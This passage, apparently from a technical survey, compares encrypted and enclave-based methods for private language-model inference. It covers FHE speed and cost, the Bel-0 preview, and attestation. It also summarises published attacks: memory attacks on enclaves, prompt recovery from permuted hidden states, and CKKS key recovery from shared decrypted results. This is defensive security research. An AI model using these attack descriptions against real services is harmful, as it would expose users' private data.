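The two BERT-Base results make the cleanest comparison because You et al. ran THOR's own published program, with the same packing, polynomials and encryption parameters, on the same type of GPU. Better use of the hardware therefore explains essentially all of the 24-fold improvement. Newer systems aren't always faster, though. AEGIS, a 2026 system designed for long inputs, took 745 seconds on an A100 with less memory, while Cerium took about 66 seconds on one A100 for its own version of BERT-Base.

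For Llama-3-8B, the improvement is nearly twelvefold and has several causes. The later version of Cerium, presented by Jayashankar and colleagues in autumn 2026, cut their best prefill time to 43 seconds. When You and colleagues tested this version on eight H100s, it took about 1.87 seconds per layer, or 60 seconds for all 32 layers. TurboFHE ran the same algorithm in about 55 seconds. It reached 25.3 seconds only with Sylph, an algorithm that Park and colleagues developed from their January system. Sylph's code isn't public, so You and colleagues had to rebuild it from its description. Park and colleagues report 20 seconds for Sylph on eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, slightly faster than the 21.6 seconds TurboFHE took on the same cards.

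The two generation results are harder to compare. In January, Park and colleagues used a prompt of 4,096 tokens but encrypted only the last 128, and prefill took 85 seconds. Bel-0 handles far less text, encrypts all of it and runs on much more powerful GPUs.

A paper from April 2026 reports 80 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, about 40 times faster than Bel-0, but its system encrypts only some of the model's operations. The result doesn't belong in the table because leaving the hardest steps unencrypted can avoid most of the bootstrapping and key switching that make the other systems slow. Leaving those steps unencrypted also means that some computer must hold readable activations. If it is the operator's, the activations can reveal information about the prompt, and if it is the user's, the user's computer has to do part of the model's computation.

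### Bel-0's speed and limits

De Poorter (2026), Belfort's chief executive, presents Bel-0 as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*. The system runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The announcement gives its speed as about two tokens a second, and Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the more exact figure of 1.7. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that the first token arrives after 4.8 seconds.

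At those speeds, a 300-token answer takes about three minutes. It would have taken nearly three hours on Park and colleagues' January system, and about 25 hours on PUMA, the 2023 MPC system.

Whether Bel-0 is the first of its kind depends on what counts as running entirely on encrypted data. Earlier systems had already run every layer of a Llama model under encryption. Faisal reports that Bel-0 also chooses each next token under encryption, so it can generate text without the user's help. Doing this was still an open problem earlier in 2026. Anyone can try Bel-0.

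Belfort's claims about speed are less well supported. De Poorter describes Bel-0 as more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes and the first to exceed one token a second. The comparison is with Sylph, which Belfort lists at 0.083 tokens a second, or 12 seconds per token. But in slides for the 2026 FHE.org conference, Park and colleagues reported 1 second between tokens on eight RTX 5090s, with the first token after 15 seconds. Compared with that system, Bel-0 generates text at most twice as fast and starts about three times sooner, on more expensive GPUs. Whether Bel-0 was the first to exceed one token a second depends on how Park and colleagues rounded their 1-second figure.

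Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513. The encrypted key-value cache grows with every token and must stay in GPU memory. To lift the limit, Belfort would have to split the cache across several ciphertexts, adapt attention to work across them, and readjust the precision of its algorithms. The limit also restricts each conversation to one prompt and one answer, because a follow-up question would need the earlier exchange in its input.

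The preview serves one user at a time. All users currently share one secret key, so it is suitable only for test data. With individual keys, each user would have to upload about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys once, which would take an hour at 100 megabits per second. After that, each request would add about 0.5 megabytes of traffic, or 1.4 megabytes if the server streams back a 100-token answer. Gazelle, by contrast, exchanged 1,236 megabytes to classify one small photograph.

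Belfort itself recommends Bel-0's speed for work that can wait, such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight.

### Why estimates of the slowdown differ so much

Belfort says Bel-0 is about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption. In their survey of encrypted language models, Al Badawi and colleagues put the slowdown at around four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold. Part of the difference is due to progress, because the survey came out six months before Bel-0. Belfort's comparison implies an unencrypted speed of 120 tokens a second. Park and colleagues' system from January, which needs 33 seconds per token, is about 4,000 times slower than that.

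The answer also depends on whether one measures latency, throughput or price. Latency is how long one user waits, and throughput is how many tokens the hardware produces for all users.

An ordinary language model is inefficient when it serves only one person. To produce each token, the GPU has to read all the weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. If many people use the model at once, the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all of them. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, reports that one B200 GPU running Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times the size of Bel-0's, can produce 6,519 tokens a second in total while each user receives 38. That is enough for about 170 users at once. If each user receives 78 tokens a second, the total falls to 3,880.

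Bel-0 uses eight B200s to produce 1.7 tokens a second, or about 0.21 per chip. The three measures therefore give very different gaps:

| Measure | Bel-0 | Without encryption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user | 1.7 tokens/s | About 120 tokens/s | 70-fold |
| Throughput per chip | 0.21 tokens/s | 6,519 tokens/s | 31,000-fold |
| Tokens per dollar, with shared hardware | 2,800 (estimate) | 14 million | 5,000-fold |

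The first row compares the same model with and without encryption. The other two rows compare Bel-0 with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so they understate the gap for models of equal size.

The price of Bel-0 in the last row is Belfort's estimate for several users sharing one B200. The preview can't do this yet, so the cost is currently higher. SemiAnalysis's price of $0.07 per million tokens implies that a B200 costs about $1.64 an hour. At that rate, eight B200s serving one Bel-0 user would produce about 470 tokens per dollar. Belfort plans to support several users in a production release in 2027.

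Sharing a GPU among users probably helps encrypted models less than ordinary ones. Users can share the encoded weights, but each needs a separate set of evaluation keys and, in most designs, separate ciphertexts. Two sets of Bel-0's keys would exceed an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The arithmetic for one encrypted prompt also keeps a GPU much busier than that for an ordinary prompt, which leaves less capacity for other users.

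Splitting a request across several GPUs can shorten the wait but raise the cost. With TurboFHE, Llama-3-8B's prefill takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, but the eight together use 202 seconds of GPU time, more than twice as much. A company that summarises records overnight should therefore use one GPU per request, if the model fits, while a chatbot might justify eight.

Some papers report only amortised time, which is the total time divided by the number of items processed together. For NEXUS, Park and colleagues quote an amortised 51.84 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on four A100s. A user would wait longer than that for an answer, because the whole group of tokens has to finish first.

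### Faster GPUs and purpose-built chips

New GPUs have contributed less than new software. With TurboFHE, moving from one A100 to one H100 makes both BERT-Base and Llama-3-8B about 1.65 times faster. A single RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper workstation card, completes the Llama prefill in 85.3 seconds, compared with 94.5 seconds on the H100. Much of the advantage of data-centre GPUs in ordinary AI comes from fast low-precision arithmetic, but encryption needs exact integer arithmetic, which the RTX PRO 6000 does about 3.6 times faster than the H100.

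Researchers have also designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption, including CraterLake, ARK and Cinnamon, a design that combines several chips. Their published speeds come from simulations, while Cerium's were measured on real GPUs. Jayashankar and colleagues report that, on small tasks, Cerium matched CraterLake's simulated speed and came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK's and 4.4 of Cinnamon's. Cerium was the first GPU system to complete a CKKS bootstrap in under 10 milliseconds, taking 7.5 milliseconds.

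On these figures, such chips would run encrypted inference a few times faster than several GPUs already do. They could reduce the price by a larger factor if they were cheap to make or used little power. But Jayashankar and colleagues consider them impractical for widespread production at present because they need the most advanced manufacturing processes and expensive memory.

### How cheap could it become?

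Belfort aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029. It plans to release Bel-1, a model designed for encrypted computation, in 2027, followed by dedicated hardware. Bel-1 is meant to have 27 billion weights, and its successor, Bel-2, 70 billion. Bel-1 will have fewer but wider layers, according to Faisal. That should help because GPUs can divide the work within a layer but have to run the layers one after another.

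Encrypted inference can compete on cost more easily with in-house hosting than with an ordinary cloud service, because a company's own machine is often idle. A B200 at $1.64 an hour costs about $39 a day, whether or not anyone uses it. At Belfort's estimated 2,800 tokens per dollar, the same money would buy about 110,000 encrypted tokens, or about 370 answers of 300 tokens. A company that needs fewer answers a day would pay less for the encrypted service, if Belfort achieved its estimate and charged only for the hardware.

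However, Llama 3.1 8B doesn't require a B200. Its 16 gigabytes of weights fit on a gaming card such as the RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. A company that wants privacy with a model of this size can run it on an office computer, without the slowdown from encryption. Encryption is more useful for models that are too large to run this way or whose owners won't release the weights. The value of Belfort's target therefore depends on how well its methods work for much larger models, and Belfort acknowledges on its page that Llama 3.1 8B falls far short of the best models in reasoning and knowledge.

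The recent rate of improvement favours Belfort, but some causes of that improvement can't continue for long. For one layer of Llama-3-8B with the same algorithm, TurboFHE and Cerium use almost the same amount of computation, 11.03 and 11.05 seconds of GPU time. TurboFHE is faster because its GPUs spend less time waiting. Because the two systems were developed separately, their similar totals suggest that programmers have already found most of the easy savings on current GPUs. Better algorithms can still make a large difference, as Sylph did, and so could models designed for encryption.

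The size of the best models is a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion weights has 125 times as many as Bel-0. If the time grew in proportion, each token would take about 74 seconds on the same hardware, and a 300-token answer about six hours. Many large models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Under encryption, the operator can't see which weights those are, so it would have to use all of them or find a way to hide the selection.

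Long prompts are also difficult. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is about 780 times as long as Bel-0's maximum and requires about 610,000 times as many attention scores. At Cachemir's size per token, the encrypted key-value cache would take up about 1.7 terabytes. Models that reason at length before answering are difficult to run too, since Bel-0 would need more than an hour and a half to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning, even if it had no length limit.

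Ordinary inference is also getting cheaper. According to SemiAnalysis, a million tokens from Llama 3.3 70B cost $0.18 on an H100 and $0.07 on a B200, so the price Belfort has to beat in 2029 will probably be lower than today's.

Belfort regards most of Bel-0's limits as engineering problems and lists speed, model size and cost as the central research challenges. Park and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider it impractical to encrypt the whole process, because long conversations, retrieved documents, images and step-by-step reasoning all add tokens. Their system therefore encrypts only the end of the prompt.

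## Faster methods with weaker guarantees: sealed hardware and disguised activations

Fully homomorphic encryption is slow because the operator's machines compute only on ciphertext. Two faster approaches use ordinary arithmetic. An enclave works on the readable prompt but seals it inside a chip. A disguise scheme scrambles the activations, and the weights to match, so that any computer can run the model on scrambled data. With either approach, a large model can run at close to its normal speed. The protection depends on nobody being able to get into the chip or undo the scrambling, and researchers found ways to do both in 2025 and 2026.

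### How a user checks an enclave

Intel's older design, SGX, seals off a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which newer servers use, seal off a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A cloud server usually runs many virtual machines under a control program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to block that access.

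A request to such a machine typically goes like this:

1. The operator starts the virtual machine. The chip computes a measurement of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
2. The chip picks a key for this virtual machine and uses it to encrypt everything the machine writes to memory. The data are readable only inside the processor.
3. The software in the virtual machine makes a key pair and asks the chip for an attestation report. The report contains the measurement and the new public key, and the chip signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
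4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it.
5. The software decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the user.

A matching measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. If the approved program copies every prompt to a log, the attestation is still valid. Someone the user trusts therefore has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the expected measurement.

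### Confidential computing on GPUs

Large models need GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential computing mode since the H100. In this mode, the GPU computes on unencrypted numbers at full speed, but data must be encrypted when it moves between the main processor and the GPU.

These transfers account for much of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified them as an important source of overhead, and another that found that switching between models takes longer in this mode. A service that loads one model and keeps it on the GPU avoids most of these transfers. Models that need several servers are harder to protect efficiently, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

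PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts them in advance. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PipeLLM's loss of throughput is less than 20% for models with 13 to 175 billion weights. Even with a 20% loss, a B200 would produce more than 20,000 times as many tokens a second as Bel-0 does per chip.

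The user has to trust that Nvidia's design works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the design's security, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

### What outsiders can verify in today's services

Apple publishes the software that runs on Private Cloud Compute, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server whose measurement appears in a public log. Researchers can therefore examine the same software that handles real requests. They have no comparable way to check that each chip behaves as Apple describes. Apple designs the chips used in its own data centres and also runs the service, so users there have no independent manufacturer to rely on.

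Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs on Google's own AI chips and in its data centres, so users also depend on one company for both the service and much of the hardware.

Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for business customers, in September 2026, at no extra charge. The system combines Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere registers the approved hardware and software measurements with an Intel service, which checks each virtual machine against them as it starts. Customers can check the attestation with open-source tools.

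At launch, customers still had to trust Cohere's account of what the approved software does with their data. The company plans to publish the code so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export anything. A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only when the machine starts.

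Even a correct attestation may come from the wrong machine. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers showed that an attacker could redirect a connection so that a user's device checks a genuine server but encrypts the data to a compromised one. This is possible because attestation establishes which software is running, but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which uses enclaves for AI features in WhatsApp.

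### Attacks on the hardware

Several recent attacks exploit a compromise in how servers encrypt memory. Early SGX, which Intel built for personal computers, could protect up to 512 megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped some safeguards to raise the limit to a terabyte on servers. The same data at the same address now always produce the same ciphertext, so someone who watches the memory can tell when a value repeats.

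The processor also can't check whether the data it reads back are the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If somebody blocks a new entry, the owner unlocks the notebook, reads the old entry and sees nothing wrong.

Watching a server's memory was once thought to require about $170,000 of equipment. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. The university KU Leuven says the device for its Battering RAM attack costs less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes another attack that used cheap second-hand electronics. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that both Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail and DDRop work with its successor, DDR5.

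The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two more attacks, which became public in November 2026. Both require control of the hypervisor, which a cloud company's administrators already have, but neither involves tampering with the memory hardware. Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the software that starts the server.

| Attack | Public since | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Source |
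|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Physical | Secrets from protected servers | KU Leuven |
| WireTap | 2025 | Physical | An attestation key for SGX | SecurityWeek |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from a SEV-SNP machine | Chuang and colleagues |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical, plus control of the hypervisor and BIOS | The memory of a TDX machine; forged TDX attestation | De Meulemeester and colleagues |
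| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Power to read and change a SEV-SNP machine's memory; forged attestation | The Hacker News |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Processor register contents and a disk-encryption key from a SEV-SNP machine | The Hacker News |

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single leaked prompt, because whoever has it can sign a report for an unprotected program and the user's device will accept the report. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues ran GPU programs outside any enclave and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

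### What the manufacturers replied

Intel doesn't think the 2025 attacks expose flaws in its products. In a statement on Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel (2025) wrote that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or outdated data. It had described these limits in 2021 and did not plan to register a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates for TEE.fail, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

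Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so an update couldn't fix the problem. For attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommends an optional mode that checks whether anyone has altered the memory. This mode would stop DDRop from reading another customer's virtual machine, but DDRop can still forge attestation.

AMD did act on Mior and Skyfall, because it promises protection against a malicious hypervisor and BIOS. AMD's first fixes were dated 12 August, according to The Hacker News. It planned to send server makers further updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers have to get the BIOS update from their server's maker. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, but the researchers tested only one processor model.

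Physical attacks matter because confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, which physically holds the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could be a technician with access to the racks, someone who tampers with parts in transit, or an authority that compels access. For the doctor who pastes a patient's history into a chatbot, an enclave still prevents most of the leaks that are more likely to happen, such as through troubleshooting logs or an administrator's accidental backup. It gives much less protection against a provider that chooses or is ordered to open the machine.

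Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a processor is in a known data centre, or by accepting only specific processors. This excludes a stranger with a modified server at home. But the user must then trust the data centre's owner again, at least to keep intruders away from the machines.

### Running the model on scrambled numbers

Many existing data centres have chips without confidential computing, which Lin and colleagues give as one reason to look for a method that needs no special hardware. Disguise schemes can reorder the numbers in a neural network because much of the network works equally well on them in a different order.

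The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), from the earlier example of the diagonal method, turns (5, 6) into (17, 39). Suppose the user swaps the input's entries and sends (6, 5). If the operator uses a version of the matrix with its two columns swapped and its two rows swapped, so that the rows are (4, 3) and (2, 1), the result is (39, 17). The user swaps the entries back to get (17, 39). ReLU also works on swapped entries, because it treats each one separately. So does normalisation, because the root mean square is the same in any order.

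A function is equivariant if disguising its input has the same effect as disguising its output. Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, build a method called Equivariant Encryption on this property. Someone the user trusts transforms the model once, in advance. After that, the operator does about as many additions and multiplications as for the original model, without noise, levels or bootstrapping. The definition requires that

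decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p)

for any input p, where F can be any linear operation or one of a set of non-linear functions that includes ReLU, GELU, SiLU and normalisation.

This looks much like the definition of FHE, but it runs far faster. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the disguised model took 456 seconds, about 9% longer than the original's 419. When the software processed 256 requests at once, the two were equally fast.

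### Why a huge number of keys is not a proof

In their comparison with homomorphic encryption, Buban and colleagues attribute their method's security to a "large combinatorial space", meaning there are too many possible disguises to try them all. They consider a disguise that replaces each token with another according to a secret list. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has an astronomical number of such lists. Pal, Choi and colleagues calculate in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that even a vector with 1,000 entries has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders.

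This stops only an attacker who tries every possibility. A newspaper puzzle that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such puzzles by hand because some letters are more common than others and words have familiar patterns. Buban and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could similarly use the frequency of common tokens and the rules of grammar. They describe three ways of searching for the secret list and argue that the search would be very hard with a large vocabulary, but they don't prove that no better attack exists.

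FHE's security proof, by contrast, covers every method of attack, provided ring-LWE is hard. A fixed list of replacements also fails the guessing game that defines semantic security. If one prompt is "yes yes" and the other is "yes no", the operator can tell which is which by checking whether the two disguised tokens match. FHE passes because it adds fresh randomness to each encryption, so two encryptions of the same word look unrelated.

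The paper is also inconsistent about what Equivariant Encryption hides. It claims activations never appear in plaintext on the server, but elsewhere it attributes the method's speed to leaving complex operations in plaintext.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

Disguise schemes have to hide activations from an operator who knows a lot about the model. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that activations are easy to turn back into text when the weights are public.

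Their attack works because, in most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can guess the prompt one token at a time and check each guess by running the model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token prompts, but guessing token by token takes at most 6.4 million tries. Using a language model to suggest likely tokens first cuts the average to about 100 tries per token and the total time to around two minutes.

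Permuting the hidden states hardly helps. If a scheme shuffles the numbers within each state, the attacker sorts them before comparing states. For example, (7, 2, 5) and (5, 7, 2) both become (2, 5, 7). A real state has thousands of entries, so two different states almost never match after sorting. If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker can still recover the order, because only one state can come from the first token alone, only one from the first two, and so on.

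The team tested this on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens each, with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), a companion paper, reports how many prompts the attack recovered without a single error:

| Hidden states | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not disguised | 100% | 99.7–100% |
| Numbers and tokens both shuffled | 99.0–99.9% | 97.6–98.9% |

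The ranges cover six layers at different depths. The attack worked nearly as well deep in the network as in the first layer, so running the first few layers on the user's computer isn't enough to protect the prompt.

These results undermine three published schemes. PermLLM uses MPC for most of the computation but reveals permuted values for the non-linear functions, which saves a lot of communication. STIP gives the operator permuted weights and permuted embeddings. Centaur adds secret sharing to a similar design. The operator in STIP and Centaur doesn't have the model's embedding table but can often reconstruct it from the last layer's weights or from many users' requests, as Thomas and colleagues explain. Thomas and colleagues did not test Equivariant Encryption.

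Besides counting the possible permutations, STIP and Centaur cite a theorem that, by a standard statistical measure, a permuted vector is on average less closely related to the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's entries is. They conclude that the original would be very hard to recover. Thomas and colleagues reply that one such number can be enough, because the attacker only has to identify which of 128,000 candidate tokens produced the vector, and different candidates nearly always give different numbers.

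### Do hidden states always determine the prompt?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for a standard transformer with random initial weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts give exactly the same final hidden state is zero. This holds even though many parts of a transformer are not injective on their own, meaning that they can give the same output for different inputs. Normalisation, for instance, turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into the same vector.

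The argument relies on the smoothness of the model's functions, which makes the difference between any two prompts' final states change smoothly with the weights. Such a difference is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing on it. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the difference isn't zero. They also prove that training doesn't move the weights into the thin set. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same state.

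The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. Rounding the weights or activations to a few bits, which many services do to save memory, could in principle make two prompts collide.

Injectivity alone doesn't make a system insecure. An FHE ciphertext also determines its message, since otherwise the key-holder couldn't decrypt it. Security depends on whether someone without the key can find the message in a reasonable time. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the prompt from undisguised hidden states, in a number of steps that grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Like the attack in *Hidden No More*, it guesses one token at a time, and it needs the hidden states of every token at some layer. Recovering a whole prompt from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but the researchers left an efficient method to future work. *Recovering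 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses GPT-2 to study another approach, which also uses the states at every position.

An operator normally has all of those states, and they are as sensitive as the prompt. The same is true of a stored key-value cache.

### The designers' replies

*PermLLM* (2024) had already conceded that it had no information-theoretic proof of security, meaning one that holds however much computing power an attacker has. It argued that only the user receives the permuted values. If that is right, the user would learn nothing new about the prompt by attacking them. That argument doesn't apply to STIP, where the operator sees the permuted values.

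Two papers from 2026 propose stronger disguises. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* also reports that STIP's security collapses when the model is public. Its scheme relies on the difficulty of separating mixed signals, such as individual voices in a recording of a crowd. *Privacy from Symmetry* changes the transformer so that it works on vectors rotated in any of infinitely many directions. The modified models predict text almost as well as the originals, but the paper concedes that a server with enough observations might match the rotated tokens to the public vocabulary, as one would solve a letter-substitution puzzle.

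Lin and colleagues make the largest claims, for ByteDance's AloePri system. The user's side replaces each token according to a secret list, then adds random noise to the weights and transforms them to hide the list. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion weights, accuracy fell by at most 3.5% and speed stayed about the same. Several known attacks recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. Some earlier disguises reduced accuracy by more than 30% and still let attackers recover over half the tokens.

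Lin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much their scheme leaks, which gives it more theoretical support than a count of permutations would. But a limited leak is a weaker guarantee than semantic security, and 5% of a 1,000-token medical record is still 50 tokens. Resisting known attacks is also little evidence that a scheme will resist future ones, and a new attack succeeded against STIP within about a year. The user's side needs the weights to transform the model, so the scheme doesn't suit an owner who wants to keep them secret.

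Thomas and colleagues propose a replacement called Cascade. It divides the tokens of a prompt among several computers, so no single one has the complete sequence of hidden states that the attack needs. They analyzed and tested Cascade and found it secure against their own attack and earlier ones. As with MPC, the user has to trust the computers' owners not to pool what they see.

### Combining enclaves with encryption

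Enclaves and FHE have different weaknesses, and some systems, such as Bifrost (2026), combine the two methods. If the enclave in such a system fails, the consequences depend on where the secret key is.

If the enclave has the key, it can decrypt a noisy ciphertext, compute softmax exactly and encrypt the result again. This would replace bootstrapping and high-degree polynomials with a few ordinary calculations. The GPUs outside the enclave would handle only ciphertext, so they would need no special protection. However, an attack like Mior or DDRop could expose the key and every prompt encrypted with it.

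If the key stays with the user, the enclave can run the whole FHE program on data it can't read, so an attack on the hardware reveals only ciphertext. The enclave's attestation gives the user some evidence that the operator ran the right program, which FHE alone doesn't provide. This arrangement is at least as slow as ordinary FHE.

Andreoletti and colleagues favour enclaves now and FHE later, with designs that add cryptography to reduce the reliance on hardware as a middle stage. They published this advice in January 2026, before DDRop, Mior, Skyfall and Bel-0. Enclaves now look weaker and FHE faster, but a confidential GPU may lose less than a fifth of its throughput, while encrypted tokens still cost thousands of times as much as ordinary ones. For a large chatbot, most companies could therefore still afford only enclaves. For a small task such as Apple's landmark search, FHE is already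 practical, so a company has less reason to rely on a sealed chip.

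## What the encryption leaves uncovered: keys, shared results, traffic and correctness

Fully homomorphic encryption doesn't rely on a sealed chip, so attacks such as Mior and DDRop don't threaten it. But its security proof covers only an operator who has ciphertexts and evaluation keys and never sees the secret key or a decrypted result. In a real service, software holds the secret key, people pass results on, a network carries the traffic, and the operator may run the wrong program.

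### Who holds the key

Whoever has the secret key can read the prompt, the activations and the answer. When De Poorter announced Bel-0, he wrote that only the user holds the key that decrypts the answer, so neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see it. On its chat page, Belfort invites questions on "what you'd never tell the cloud" and suggests lab results and clients' portfolios as topics.

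In the public preview, however, all users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed, the starting value from which software generates the key. Anyone who obtains a preview ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, including Belfort, whose server receives all of them. The preview demonstrates the technique but doesn't yet protect users' data, and the chat page warns visitors not to submit real sensitive data.

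Belfort says it chose a shared key for the preview and that the system does not require one. With one key, the server stores only one set of evaluation keys, whereas separate sets for 1,000 users would take up 45 terabytes. Belfort also says that testers have already run Bel-0 with individual keys and that future releases will generate each user's key on the user's own device.

Users will still have to trust the client software, as Belfort acknowledges, because it handles the unencrypted prompt and holds the key. Bel-0's client runs in a web browser, and a browser normally downloads a page's code from the provider. A dishonest provider could send one user an altered version that copies the key, and the user probably wouldn't notice. An installed program that outsiders have audited would reduce this risk.

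Designs that pack several users' prompts into one ciphertext, as MOAI's column packing may require, need those users to share a key. Any of them who obtains the ciphertext can then read all the prompts in it.

### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that sharing a decrypted CKKS result can give an attacker new information, even if the key never leaves the user's device, because the result still contains some of the noise. With an exact scheme, sharing a result seems harmless, since an attacker who knows the inputs and the function can already compute it.

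The toy scheme shows why. Its secret was 13, and (57, 931) was an encryption of 3 at a scale of 64. To decrypt, the key-holder computes

b − a·s = 931 − 57 × 13 = 190,

which is 3 × 64 − 2. An exact scheme would round this and return 3. CKKS doesn't round, so it returns 190/64 = 2.96875.

Somebody who has the ciphertext and sees 2.96875 can multiply it by 64 to get back to 190. Rearranging the decryption equation then gives

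57s = 931 − 190 = 741 (mod 1,024),

and the only solution is 13. The shared result contains the error that was protecting the secret, so subtracting it leaves an equation that school algebra can solve. The attacker doesn't even need to know that the message was 3.

In real CKKS, a and s are polynomials, and one equation between polynomials usually determines every coefficient of the secret, so a single shared result can be enough to recover s. The attacker first has to turn the published vector back into a polynomial, which introduces small floating-point errors. Rounding removes these errors if each coefficient is off by less than one half.

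Li and Micciancio tested the attack on HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, the main open-source libraries that implemented CKKS. They computed the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers, and polynomial approximations of the logistic and exponential functions, with 100 runs for each setting. In most settings, every run recovered the secret key in seconds. The exceptions were extreme settings, such as a variance computed at a scale of 2⁵⁰ on numbers of 64 or more, where the floating-point errors were too large to round away. They also describe a second attack that covers such cases in theory, but it needs lattice calculations too large for existing software.

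The flaw was in the definition of security, which did not cover decrypted results. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and its security proof was valid. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees the decrypted results of honest computations.

Sharing decrypted results with someone who can also see the ciphertexts can expose the key. A doctor who keeps a chatbot's answer private avoids this risk, because the operator never sees the decrypted answer. Li and Micciancio give the example of several hospitals that encrypt their records under one key and let investigators ask for statistics. An investigator who receives a harmless average could recover the key and decrypt the whole database. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes companies that pool encrypted data to train a model and each receive a decrypted copy of the model. Any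 of them could then decrypt the others' data.

### Hiding the error with more noise

The standard fix is to add fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. In the toy scheme, the key-holder could add 20 to 190 and publish 210/64, or about 3.28. The attacker would compute 931 − 210 = 721 and solve 57s = 721, which gives 857 instead of the secret key, 13. The added noise also makes the published result less accurate, since the right answer is 3.

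In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved that adding a large amount of noise drawn from a bell curve secures CKKS, and that a much smaller amount leaves it open to attack. The usual 128-bit security level requires about 75 bits of noise, where each bit doubles the noise's size. They also propose a more relaxed definition of security, which tolerates an attack if its statistical advantage is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, however much computing power the attacker has. This lowers the requirement to about 45 bits.

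Even 45 bits would drown out a message encoded at a scale of 2⁴², as in the parameter set described earlier. Designers who want to share results therefore need a larger scale for the final ciphertext. This requires a larger modulus, which slows the computation.

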